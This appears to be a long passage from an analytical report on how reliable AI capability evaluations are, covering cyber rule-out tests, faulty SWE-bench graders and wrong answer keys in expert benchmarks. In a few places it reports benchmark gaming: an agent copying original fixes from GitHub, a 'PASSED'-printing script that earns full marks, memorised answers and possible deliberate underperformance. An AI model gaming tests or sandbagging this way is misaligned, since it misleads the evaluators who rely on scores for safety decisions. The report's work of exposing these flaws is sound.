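The decision that Gemini 3 Pro was below the capability threshold relied partly on the 13 failures, so the strength of that evidence matters. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out what a result of zero can establish in a different kind of test, where evaluators send a model requests for harmful material and count how often it complies. If 520 requests produce no harmful output, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harmful output is 0.57%, or about one in 174.

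This calculation assumes that the 520 prompts are independent. Real prompt sets often contain many rewordings of a few originals, which makes the true upper limit higher than 0.57%.

How to count Gemini 3 Pro's failures depends on the same assumption. If each of the 13 challenges had 75 attempts, there were 975 failures, and if those were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be 0.3% per attempt. But attempts at the same challenge are far from independent. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the standard correction reduces the 975 failures to the equivalent of about 26 independent ones. Kaur insists that evaluators name the unit they are counting. For the share of challenges a model can solve at all, the unit is the challenge, so the count is 13.

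An upper limit of 21% is useful only if a model at the capability threshold would do better than that. Kaur's paper has a formula for this second step. Call the share of challenges that a model at the threshold would solve *q*₁, and the share for a model safely below it *q*₀. After *n* failures and no successes, evaluators should multiply their odds that the model is at the threshold by

( (1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀) )ⁿ

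| Solved by a model at the threshold | Solved by a model safely below | Effect of 13 failures on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | divided by about 2,100 |
| 20% | 10% | divided by 4.6 |
| 10% | 5% | divided by 2 |

Thirteen failures are therefore either overwhelming evidence or almost none, depending on two numbers that Google DeepMind did not publish. Kaur would measure the first number with a positive control, a model already known to have the ability, but there was no obvious candidate in November 2025.

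Results from later models partly fill this gap. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) identifies the end-to-end set as CyScenarioBench, a test by the security company Irregular. Irregular confirmed to Epoch that results from different developers are comparable. On this test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 completed 16.6% of runs, Claude Mythos Preview 29.2% and Claude Mythos 5 36.7%. A model as strong as Mythos Preview would fail 13 such challenges at most about 1% of the time, and one as strong as Opus 4.8 at most 9% of the time. So Gemini 3 Pro was very probably weaker than Mythos Preview and probably weaker than Opus 4.8. But these models are positive controls for Google's threshold only if they are at or above it. If a model at the threshold would solve just one challenge in ten, it would fail all 13 about a quarter of the time.

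Kaur shows that for the rarest harmful outputs, testers cannot certify a model as safe with any feasible number of prompts, because even an unsafe model would nearly always produce a clean result. Designers of capability tests can avoid this problem by choosing tasks that any model at the threshold should often solve. If a model solves none of them, that is strong evidence that it is below the threshold, even if there are only a few tasks. Such a rule-out test fails if the tasks are harder than the threshold requires.

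The end-to-end challenges may be too hard in this sense. Google's threshold concerns help to attackers, and a model that completes most of an attack before getting stuck could still help a skilled person substantially. The count of completed challenges leaves out this partial progress. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, instead counts how many steps of a simulated attack a model completes.

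A score of zero is also weaker evidence of inability if the model holds back on purpose. Google DeepMind looked for this in Gemini 3 Pro and found no examples, although in some other tests the model showed that it knew it was in an artificial environment. According to thezvi, Argon recognises tests much more often.

### Forty out of forty, and the models above it

Cybench, another capture-the-flag test, has 40 tasks from four professional competitions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a near-perfect score with 30 attempts per task. A perfect 40 out of 40 would put the true rate above 93%, but it would set no upper limit on the model's ability because the test has no harder tasks.

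Allowing many attempts makes a test reach its ceiling sooner. A model that succeeded in only 13% of its attempts at each task would have an even chance of solving all 40 tasks if allowed 30 attempts at each. If it did, it would score the same as a far more capable model that solves every task on the first try. Also reporting the single-attempt success rate would distinguish such models for longer.

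Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a case in which this ceiling misled people. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as a leap in cyber ability and restricted access to it. Sceptics answered that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests, and that its release had caused no catastrophe. Epoch combined about fifteen tests into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

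Models already scored near the maximum on many of the tests in the first comparisons, but newer tests left more room for improvement. ExploitBench has 41 real flaws in a component of web browsers and awards partial credit, and ExploitGym has 898 flaws across several kinds of software. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from large gains on these two tests, on AISI's simulated networks and on a test of financial software.

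Saturation caused only part of the confusion, since some evaluators had tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview that really was close to GPT-5.5. The two intervals also overlap between 3 and 5 months. This overlap leaves the size of the gap uncertain, but the difference remains because the models took many of the same tests and part of the error affects both equally.

Harder tests can also be too small. On one of AISI's two simulated networks, Mythos Preview completed the full attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and every other model failed all 10. If Mythos Preview and one rival were equally able and succeeded three times between them, all three successes would be Mythos Preview's about 11% of the time. The result shows that Mythos Preview can complete the attack, but ten attempts provide little evidence of how much more often it would do so than its rival.

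The highest achievable score on a test can also be well below 100%. CyberGym has 1,507 known flaws, and Epoch judged that about 5% of the descriptions were too vague to identify the right one. It therefore treated 95% as the ceiling, though it suspects that even this is too high. ExploitGym's designers estimated that only 60% to 70% of its flaws can be exploited in the way the test requires. Epoch therefore treated 65% as a perfect score, so a raw score of 60% would be close to saturation.

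Epoch knew of no unsaturated test of finding new flaws in source code, as opposed to exploiting known ones, so it looked at the number of serious flaws that 21 organisations had recorded publicly. In May 2026 this number was 262% above its 2025 average. But Anthropic had also put up to $100 million of computing credits into the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. A real-world count has no ceiling, but it depends on both the model's ability and the money spent on using it. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

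Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (July 2026) reported that US federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for measuring what frontier models can do. The industry had already begun redesigning its own cyber tests.

### When an early alert is enough

Google DeepMind has a reasonable answer to complaints about a 12-item test near its ceiling: an alert only has to prompt a closer study. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, likewise allows for thresholds that trigger further assessment, stronger safeguards or both. On this view, it does not matter that a score of 11 out of 12 cannot distinguish a good hacker from an outstanding one, because the score is already high enough to prompt a closer study.

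This answers the objection if the closer study can tell the difference. For Gemini 3 Pro, it did so to some extent. The model scored well below the maximum on the end-to-end challenges, and later models scored higher. Google DeepMind also kept its cyber safeguards in place while the alert was active, which limited the harm a wrong conclusion could do.

The answer is weaker when every new model sets off the alert. Google DeepMind describes the alert as a safety buffer. If a model stays below it, the company can assume that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the capability threshold. The company has not been able to make that assumption for cyber since Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each decision has depended on the follow-up tests, so outsiders need to see the size, difficulty and results of those tests. The Gemini 3.1 Pro model card gives only the conclusion.

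### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI first said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had Critical cyber ability, then said in September 2026 that the model had reached that level. The two claims require different evidence. A saturated test can support the first by showing that the old argument for safety no longer holds, but it cannot support the second.

OpenAI's framework places a model at Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Epoch's list of the cyber tests OpenAI had reported for earlier models includes professional capture-the-flag exercises, 34 web applications with known flaws, and 15 simulated networks, where a model passes if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. A model that passed on all 15 networks would have a true pass rate above 82% on networks of that kind. That result would not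 show whether it could also break into a well-defended real system.

Direct demonstrations are better evidence for this kind of claim. Kaur calculates that if a test procedure would wrongly credit an incapable model 1% of the time, one reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 100. When success is rare, no run of failures can count as strongly against the ability. A single break-in would still not satisfy the word "many" in OpenAI's definition. Evaluators would need successes on a range of systems as well defended as real ones, and a check that each success was genuine.

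## Faulty graders in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

The 50% line for Claude Opus 4.6 only makes sense if the graders accept correct fixes. In 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark behind that test, and then its intended successor, SWE-bench Pro. It found that many of the graders in both reject correct work. As a result, even a perfect programmer can't score 100%, and reaching 50% takes more ability than intended. The problem is probably worst among the hardest tasks, which Anthropic used.

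### How hidden tests grade a fix

In both benchmarks, each task comes from a change that a developer made to a real software project to fix a bug or add a feature. The model's code has to pass two sets of unit tests that the model never sees. The first set failed before the developer's change and passed afterwards, so it checks that the problem is gone. The second set passed both before and after the change, so it checks that nothing else broke.

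The developer wrote the first set of tests to confirm one particular fix, so they can fail solutions that correctly fix the problem described in the task. One Verified task concerns diagrams drawn by pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The developer's fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name. The name isn't in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses another name fails with an import error. OpenAI calls such tests narrow. Wide tests check for behavior that the task description doesn't include. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the developer had fixed three bugs at once, but the task describes only one. Models often fix that one correctly and then fail the tests for the other two.

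Tests can also be too weak. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, describe a Pro task that asks for a cache, a store of recently used data. The tests check only how the code handles errors, so a cache that never stores or returns anything passes. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes passing the developers' tests as necessary but not sufficient for a correct fix. Passing isn't always necessary, though, because the narrow tests fail some correct fixes.

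SWE-bench Pro originally ran its tests in the same environment the agent had worked in, so an agent could pass without changing the code. Dan and colleagues showed that a program could get full marks by replacing Python with a script that prints "PASSED".

### What the audits found

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to get rid of unfair tests. The company had 93 developers screen 1,699 tasks, with three developers on each, and dropped any task in which even one of them saw a serious fault. This removed 68% of the tasks, and OpenAI drew the benchmark's 500 from the rest.

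SWE-bench Verified still contained faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because o3, an older OpenAI model, did not consistently solve them in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%): 49 had narrow tests, 26 had wide tests and 7 had other problems.

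OpenAI also looked for signs that models had been trained on the tasks, since both the bug reports and the fixes are public. It used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from the original code word for word. Because GPT-5 had been given the answers, OpenAI used another model to check, in the strongest cases, that GPT-5's questions hadn't revealed too much.

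OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of Pro's 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the 731. In a parallel review, with five engineers on each task, the engineers found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI put the share of broken tasks at about 30%. It did not examine the other 445 tasks as closely, so the true number could be higher.

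OpenAI ran both audits and is not a neutral party. It helped create Verified, its models compete on both benchmarks, and a developer whose scores have stopped rising has a reason to blame the test. OpenAI's February report also names only a few of the 82 tasks, so outsiders can't check the count. But both audits reflect badly on benchmarks OpenAI had recommended, and other researchers have since found similar problems.

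Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two AI models read the description and tests of every task. They flagged a task when both models judged that the tests would reject some reasonable correct fix. In one flagged task, a web form crashes when a user submits an enormous year. According to the description, a fix only has to stop the crash, but the tests require the form to return exactly "0-0-0". This method flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 of the 731 Pro tasks (35%). On tasks already known to be faulty or sound, it caught 89% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

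Aggarwal and Hu also tested the flags. They had a model loosen the tests of the flagged Verified tasks, then regraded 2,186 fixes that had failed, and 61% passed. Because loosening any test lets more fixes pass, they did the same to tasks that neither model had flagged, where 29% passed. The gap supports the flags, although some of the 61% are probably wrong fixes that passed only because the tests were looser.

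Dan and colleagues, whose team includes one of SWE-bench Pro's original authors, repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%). That figure overstates the problem, because 223 of the repairs only changed grading files, for instance to limit which tests run. In 156 tasks (21%), the main fault was that the tests required something the instructions left out or contradicted.

### How rejected work moves a cut score

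Suppose that a share *e* of a test's items reject all correct work, and that a model solves a share *s* of the sound items. Its expected score is

score = (1 − *e*) × *s*

A perfect solver has *s* = 1 and scores 1 − *e*, so this is the effective ceiling. To reach a cut score *c*, a model needs

*s* = *c* / (1 − *e*)

| Items that reject correct work | Effective ceiling | Share of sound items needed to score 50% |
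|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 10% | 90% | 56% |
| 16% | 84% | 60% |
| 30% | 70% | 71% |
| 40% | 60% | 83% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% |

With 30% of items broken in this way, a developer who sets a 50% threshold to catch any model that can do half of the work catches only models that can do at least 71% of it. A model that can do 60% of the work scores 42% and falls below the threshold. Underestimating capability is the dangerous error in a rule-out test, because developers treat a low score as reassurance.

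Broken items also shrink the score gaps between models. Two models that are 10 points apart on the sound items are only 7 points apart on the whole test. Detecting the smaller gap takes about twice as many items (1/0.7² ≈ 2).

The formula assumes that models never pass a broken item, but sometimes they do. Aggarwal and Hu looked at the 30 best public submissions to Verified and found that, on average, they solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. If a model passes a share *g* of the broken items, the requirement becomes

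*s* = (*c* − *eg*) / (1 − *e*)

With *e* at 30% and *g* at 31%, a model must solve 58% of the sound items to score 50%, compared with 71% if *g* were zero. The threshold is still too high, but by how much depends on how often the model passes items with broken graders, which may have little to do with its ability.

### When the two errors cancel

Graders that accept wrong work push scores the other way. If a further share *f* of the items accept anything at all, then, leaving aside lucky passes on the broken items, the score is

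score = (1 − *e* − *f*) × *s* + *f*

Suppose *e* and *f* are both 15%. A model that can do half of the work scores exactly 50%, because the two errors cancel. Developers who checked the test against models of about that ability would find nothing wrong with it. But a threshold set at any other score would be in the wrong place. Only models that can do at least 93% of the work would reach a cut score of 80%, and a model that can do 7% would reach a cut score of 20%.

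Something like this may be happening on SWE-bench Verified, where the median submission among the top 30 solves about 373 of the 500 tasks. Aggarwal and Hu calculate that a typical submission would gain up to 45 tasks if every fix that passed their loosened tests counted. It would also lose some if the wrong fixes that now pass were rejected. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems on Verified in which 7.8% of the fixes that passed were wrong, which would be 29 of the 373. According to Aggarwal and Hu, the stronger tests in *SWE-ABS* rejected about 20% of the fixes that the original tests had accepted from top submissions, which would be 75. The 20% figure may be too high, because stronger tests can also reject valid alternatives, as Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*. So the overall score could be about right,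 a little too low or somewhat too high.

Audits that look for only one kind of error can't settle this. *RoboBugBench* (2026), a test of robot software repair, criticises OpenAI's 2024 screening on these grounds and cites a finding that 77% of Verified tasks accept at least one incorrect fix. OpenAI's developers could report tests that were easy to game, but only in a free-text field. The July audit of Pro looked for both kinds of error. Tests that miss part of the requested work affected 4.1% of the benchmark according to the agent review and 9.4% according to the engineers, the largest disagreement between the two reviews.

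### Scores above the ceiling

The 82 faulty tasks that OpenAI found make up 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified. If no model could pass a faulty task, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up only 6 points in six months. Under the same assumption, a model with that score would be solving 97% of the sound tasks, so the benchmark could measure almost no further improvement.

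But OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. If all 31 are among the 82, a model that solved those and every sound task would score 90%. A model can therefore score above 84%, but only by solving some of the 82.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro was already above the ceiling when OpenAI published its audit. The agent review implies that about 170 tasks, not counting those whose tests are too weak, reject correct work, which puts the ceiling at 77%. The engineers' count puts it at 75%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least 26 of the tasks it should have been unable to pass, or 36 by the engineers' count, and more if it failed any sound tasks.

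One explanation is that models learned the answers in training. In a Verified task from the Django web framework, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. Agents can also look answers up. Dan and colleagues found that one frontier model had copied the original solution from GitHub on 351 of the Pro tasks it solved. When they blocked the site, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The 114 it no longer solved make up 16% of the benchmark. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had dropped Pro from its rankings before OpenAI's audit because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

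A model can also pass a faulty test legitimately. If the tests require an exact error message or a certain order of results, the model may happen to choose the same one as the developer, particularly if the surrounding code follows a clear convention. Aggarwal and Hu's pair wrongly flagged four such tasks in its accuracy check, and nearly all the top submissions pass them.

Alternatively, the audits may count too many tasks as broken. OpenAI's label for Verified covers "extremely difficult" tasks as well as impossible ones. Dan and colleagues had engineers check 200 Pro tasks that automated audits had flagged, and the engineers rejected the flags on 45 of them.

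If the audits overcounted faulty tasks, the ceiling is higher than it looks and the cut score for a capability threshold is closer to its intended level. If the model memorized or copied the answers, its score exaggerates what it could do on new work. Aggarwal and Hu suggest distinguishing memory from inference by asking models for the unstated details with and without access to the code, and by comparing models released at different times. A model that can name `edit_only` without seeing any code was probably trained on text that mentions it.

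### Flaws among the hardest tasks

A model can fail a task because the task is too hard or because the grader is wrong, and a wrong grader becomes a more likely cause as models improve. Of the 138 tasks that o3 often failed, 82 were faulty and 56 were not. If a stronger model solved half of those 56 and none of the 82, about three-quarters of its failures would be on faulty tasks. A developer who built a harder test from the tasks that models still fail would therefore collect mostly tasks with faulty graders.

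Anthropic chose its 45 tasks by estimated working time rather than by failure, which avoids the most direct form of this problem. But longer tasks still seem to have more faults, perhaps because a larger fix leaves more decisions to the programmer. Aggarwal and Hu's pair flagged 13% of the Verified tasks estimated to take under 15 minutes, 25% of those estimated to take 15 minutes to an hour, and 58% of the longer ones.

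That last group has 45 tasks, of which the pair flagged 26. OpenAI's 2024 release also lists a "hard" subset of 45 tasks that take more than an hour. The 45 "valid" tasks that Anthropic used fit the same description, so the three sets are almost certainly the same. Anthropic doesn't explain how it judged validity. If "valid" just means that the tasks passed OpenAI's 2024 screening, the label is weak evidence that they are sound, because the 82 faulty tasks passed that screening too. OpenAI has not named all 82, so we don't know how many are among Anthropic's 45.

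The answer greatly changes what the score means. Assuming no model can pass a faulty task, the table shows the share of sound tasks a model would have to solve to reach the line of 22.5, and the share Opus 4.6 solved when it scored 21.24.

| Faulty tasks among the 45 | Effective ceiling | Share of sound tasks needed to reach the line | Share that Opus 4.6 solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 47% |
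| 7 | 84% | 59% | 56% |
| 14 | 69% | 73% | 69% |
| 22 | 51% | 98% | 92% |
| 26 | 42% | impossible | impossible |

The 45 tasks would contain seven faulty ones if they were no worse than the benchmark as a whole. In the last row, the model has solved more tasks than there are sound ones, so it must have passed some faulty tasks. The top public submissions solved 16% of the flagged tasks in this group. If Opus 4.6 did the same, it solved about 4 of the 26 flagged tasks and 17 of the other 19, or 90%. It would have needed 97% of those 19 to reach Anthropic's line. A score slightly under half would then mean that the model could do nearly all the tasks the test could grade correctly.

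This is the worst case, and it relies on the judgment of two AI models. The models' 58% figure has a margin of error from 43% to 71%, and Aggarwal and Hu did not measure the models' accuracy on borderline tasks. Some of Opus 4.6's successes may be incomplete fixes that passed weak tests, or solutions it had seen in training, and either would make it less capable than the table suggests. We therefore can't conclude from the score that Opus 4.6 had reached the checkpoint. But wrongly rejected work could easily account for a gap of 1.26 tasks, since a single faulty grader can make a model fail a whole task.

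Removing the faulty tasks would fix the score ceiling but make the test smaller. With only 19 of the 45 tasks left, the standard error at a score of 50% would rise from 7.5 points to 11. Repairing the tasks avoids shrinking the test but takes a lot of work. Dan and colleagues' 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking the flagged Pro tasks. When they changed a task's instructions, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or its solution wrote a fix using only the new instructions. They kept the change only if that fix passed the hidden tests, which showed that someone could pass the task from its instructions alone.

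With network access blocked, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the repaired version, and 50 of the 51 in a hard subset. Some of the repaired instructions are more detailed, so these scores are not comparable with the old ones. But the effective ceiling is now close to 100%, and the best models have already reached it. The old, lower ceiling had made it look as though the benchmark could still measure further improvement in these models.

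## Wrong answers in expert-written science and mathematics questions

Only a handful of people may be able to check an answer key written by a specialist in a narrow field, whereas anyone who reads Python can check a unit test in SWE-bench. Audits of two tests of expert knowledge, Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, have put the share of faulty or disputed questions at 15% to 42%, depending on the test and on what the auditors counted as a fault.

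Easy tests also have wrong answer keys. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found label errors in fifteen older benchmarks. In one of them, Jake brings 6 balloons to a park and buys 3 more, and the answer key gives 9 as the number he brought. Most readers would notice that mistake. But a question in Humanity's Last Exam asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports, and checking the answer requires an anatomist or at least the relevant paper.

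### How a difficulty filter collects wrong keys

Designers of hard tests want questions that current models can't answer, so they often try each candidate question on several models and keep it only if the models fail. This also keeps questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. Similarly, most of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 often failed turned out to be faulty.

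In a hypothetical example, specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which (5%) have wrong keys, and a question is removed if a model's answer matches the key. The models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, which leaves 190. A question with a wrong key is removed only if a model gives the same wrong answer. If that happens once, 49 remain. The finished test has 239 questions, 49 of which (21%) have wrong keys.

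Bayes' rule gives the general result. Call the share of submitted questions with wrong keys *w*, the chance that such a question survives the filter *a*, and the chance that a sound question survives *b*. The share of surviving questions with wrong keys is then

*wa* / ( *wa* + (1 − *w*) *b* )

With *w* at 5% and *a* at 98%, the result depends on how strong the models are:

| Sound questions the models solve | Surviving questions with wrong keys |
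|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 95% | 51% |

A designer who filters with a stronger model therefore gets a harder test with a larger share of wrong answer keys, even if the specialists are as careful as before. Human review after the filter lowers that share. In the first example, it falls from 21% to 11% if reviewers catch half of the wrong keys and reject no sound questions.

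### How specialists wrote Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in 2025. Its 2,500 public questions cover more than a hundred subjects, and about a quarter are multiple-choice. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). Contributors received $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper.

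Each question was tested on several models, including GPT-4o and o1. A question with a short exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question passed only if all but one did. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Since a question with a wrong answer key nearly always passes, a filter this strict can multiply the error rate by up to 5.4 (70,000 / 13,000). An error rate of 5% among the attempts would become about 26%. These figures are rough because contributors could revise a question and try again, so some attempts were repeats.

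Reviewers with graduate degrees then read the surviving questions in their fields. Each question had one to three reviews in a first round, and organisers and reviewers approved the final selection in a second. But reviewers did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes, which is often too short to find a mistake in a question meant to require graduate-level expertise. Knowing this, the organisers offered rewards for reports of errors after the release and recruited students from leading US universities to solve a sample of the questions in full.

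### FutureHouse's audit and the reply

In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for scientific research, checked the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse used its own literature-search agent and independent specialists. Peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading* puts the contradicted share at 29% and links the errors to the short reviews, while Ríos traces them to the rule that models had to fail the questions. Both factors probably contributed.

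The 321 questions are all the exam had of that kind, so choosing them added no sampling error. The judgments may still be wrong, because an agent that searches the literature can misread a paper or miss the one that supports the answer key. FutureHouse also had an interest in showing that its agent was useful.

Phan and colleagues replied with lower estimates. They had specialists check 200 questions from across the exam, removed or revised questions with the kinds of faults the specialists found, and then had a new sample of 200 checked. Whenever a reviewer objected, the question's author could respond. They put the final disagreement rate at 15.4%. With 200 questions, the 95% interval is about 10% to 20%. In a separate check of biology, chemistry and health questions, the rate was about 18%.

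They also explained most of the gap between 18% and 29%. Their 18% would have risen to 25% if a single dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's method. In several cases, one reviewer knew of evidence confirming the answer, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed.

Even the exam's organisers think specialists dispute nearly one in five of its answers in these fields. They promised a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, and FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

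### The corrected edition

A much larger revision, *HLE-Verified*, followed in February 2026. Zhai, Wang and colleagues, who work at Alibaba and on its Qwen models, reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged the question, the answer and the written solution separately. Several models then tried each question eight times, and Alibaba's own experts made the final decision. They kept 668 questions unchanged and repaired 1,143 after two independent teams proposed corrections to each. They marked the remaining 689 as uncertain because settling them would take expertise or evidence they did not have.

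Many of the 1,143 repairs changed only the written solution, which has no effect on a score, so more than 27% of the exam was sound. The score changes give a better estimate of how many repairs mattered. After the corrections, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 7.85 points on all the text-only questions and 30.13 points on those with a corrected question or answer. If its score on the rest stayed the same, this second group makes up 7.85 / 30.13, or 26%, of the text-only questions. The same calculation for the other six models gives between 24% and 29%.

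Those repairs raised every model's score by 8 to 12 points. The models' ranking did not change, so the old version was adequate for ranking them. But the repairs could change a trigger decision. With a cut score of 45%, for example, Opus 4.6 would have been below the cut score on the old version, at 39%, and above it on the new one, at 47%.

The results also fit the expected effect of the difficulty filter. A question that passed the filter only because its key was wrong should be fairly easy once the key is corrected. Grok 4.1 scored 43% on the corrected questions and, by the arithmetic above, only about 24% on the others. GPT-5.2 scored 52% and 40%, respectively.

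Bias in the new answer keys could also explain this pattern. Zhai and colleagues used models to find suspicious questions and suggest repairs. Human experts made the final decisions, but if they leaned towards the models' answers, the new keys would favour models in general. Some of the other questions are also among the 689 uncertain ones and may still have wrong keys, which would make them look harder than they are.

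### FrontierMath before and after correction

Expert-written questions contain errors even in mathematics, where answer keys should be easiest to get right because a proof can settle any dispute. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's test of several hundred unpublished problems that can take mathematicians hours or days. The answers are numbers or other mathematical objects that a program can check. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) report in *FrontierMath* that expert mathematicians reviewed every problem and that second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20.

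That estimate was far too low. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* (2026) reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. Human reviewers then checked them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the version released on 12 June corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total. In Tier 4, the hardest group, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7, leaving 43.

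If the true error rate was already 42% in 2024, the second reviewers caught only about one faulty problem in eight. The comparison is rough, because the test grew after 2024 and Epoch may have applied a stricter standard in 2026. Still, a reviewer with limited time could easily accept a wrong but plausible solution to a problem that takes days to solve. By 2026, models were good enough at mathematics to help find the mistakes. If other tests follow the same course, many of their wrong answer keys will be found only when models approach the level the tests were built to detect, after developers have already relied on the scores.

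Scores on Tier 4 rose sharply over the same months. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives GPT-5.4 Pro 38% on the original version. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed 98% for its new model. Two of the 43 remaining problems are public and don't count towards scores, so 98% means 40 out of 41, or 97.6%.

The two scores come from different versions of the test, and the correction alone would have raised GPT-5.4 Pro's score. Epoch scored the original Tier 4 on 48 problems, so 38% means 18 solved. If the 12 corrected and 7 removed problems were all among those 48, and every right answer to them was marked wrong, only 29 problems were sound. A perfect solver would then have scored 60%, so nobody could have reached 98% on the old version.

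If all 18 problems that GPT-5.4 Pro solved were sound, its score on the new version would depend on how many of the 12 corrected problems it could solve.

| Corrected problems GPT-5.4 Pro would solve | Its score on the new version | Gain from the correction | Gap left between it and Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 6 points | 54 points |
| The same share as of the sound ones (62%) | 62% | 25 points | 35 points |
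| All 12 | 73% | 36 points | 24 points |

So Astra is much stronger in every row, but the correction could account for anywhere from a tenth to more than half of the 60-point rise. Measuring its share requires running the same model on both versions, as Zhai and colleagues did with Humanity's Last Exam.

OpenAI's access to the problems is another possible reason for a high score. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 questions, and can see all of them and all but 50 of the solutions. In Tier 4, OpenAI had the problems and solutions for 28 of the original 48. GPT-5.4 Pro did worse on those 28, solving 25% of them compared with 55% of the 20 that Epoch had kept back. With so few problems, the gap could be due to chance or to an uneven spread of wrong answer keys. Access can't explain much of Astra's score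 either. If OpenAI could see no more than 28 of the 41 problems in the new version, Astra solved at least 12 of the 13 or more that OpenAI couldn't see.

### When specialists disagree

Arithmetic errors in an answer key can be settled by checking the calculation, but in the experimental sciences, people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about whether a key is wrong. Phan and colleagues defend two kinds of question that outsiders tend to dispute. Some rely on what contributors learned from their own experiments and may never have published. Others ask for the most plausible of several options, so the correct answer need not be strictly true.

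The first defence is weaker than the second. If a model has learned everything in the published literature and answers from it, its answer will be marked wrong under a key based on one laboratory's unpublished experience. The contributor may well be right, but nobody else can confirm it, and the model's failure is little evidence about its ability. A question that asks for the best option is fair as long as the wording makes clear that the solver should choose on that basis.

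Missing assumptions cause similar arguments. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts regrade models' answers to leading physics tests. It counts a missing assumption as the test's fault only if the answer depends on it and a solver cannot infer it unambiguously from the question. Physicists could apply this rule and still disagree about what a competent solver should infer. The paper separates such faults from grader errors, where a program rejects a correct answer because the model wrote it in a different but equivalent form.

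The number of errors found also depends on how evaluators combine the reviewers' opinions. Suppose three specialists review each question, and each wrongly objects to 5% of sound keys and notices half of the wrong ones. If one objection is enough to flag a key, the reviewers catch 88% of the wrong keys but also flag 14% of the sound ones. If a majority must object, they flag fewer than 1% of the sound keys but miss half of the wrong ones. On these assumptions, the organisers' 18% could be too low and the 25% from single objections too high.

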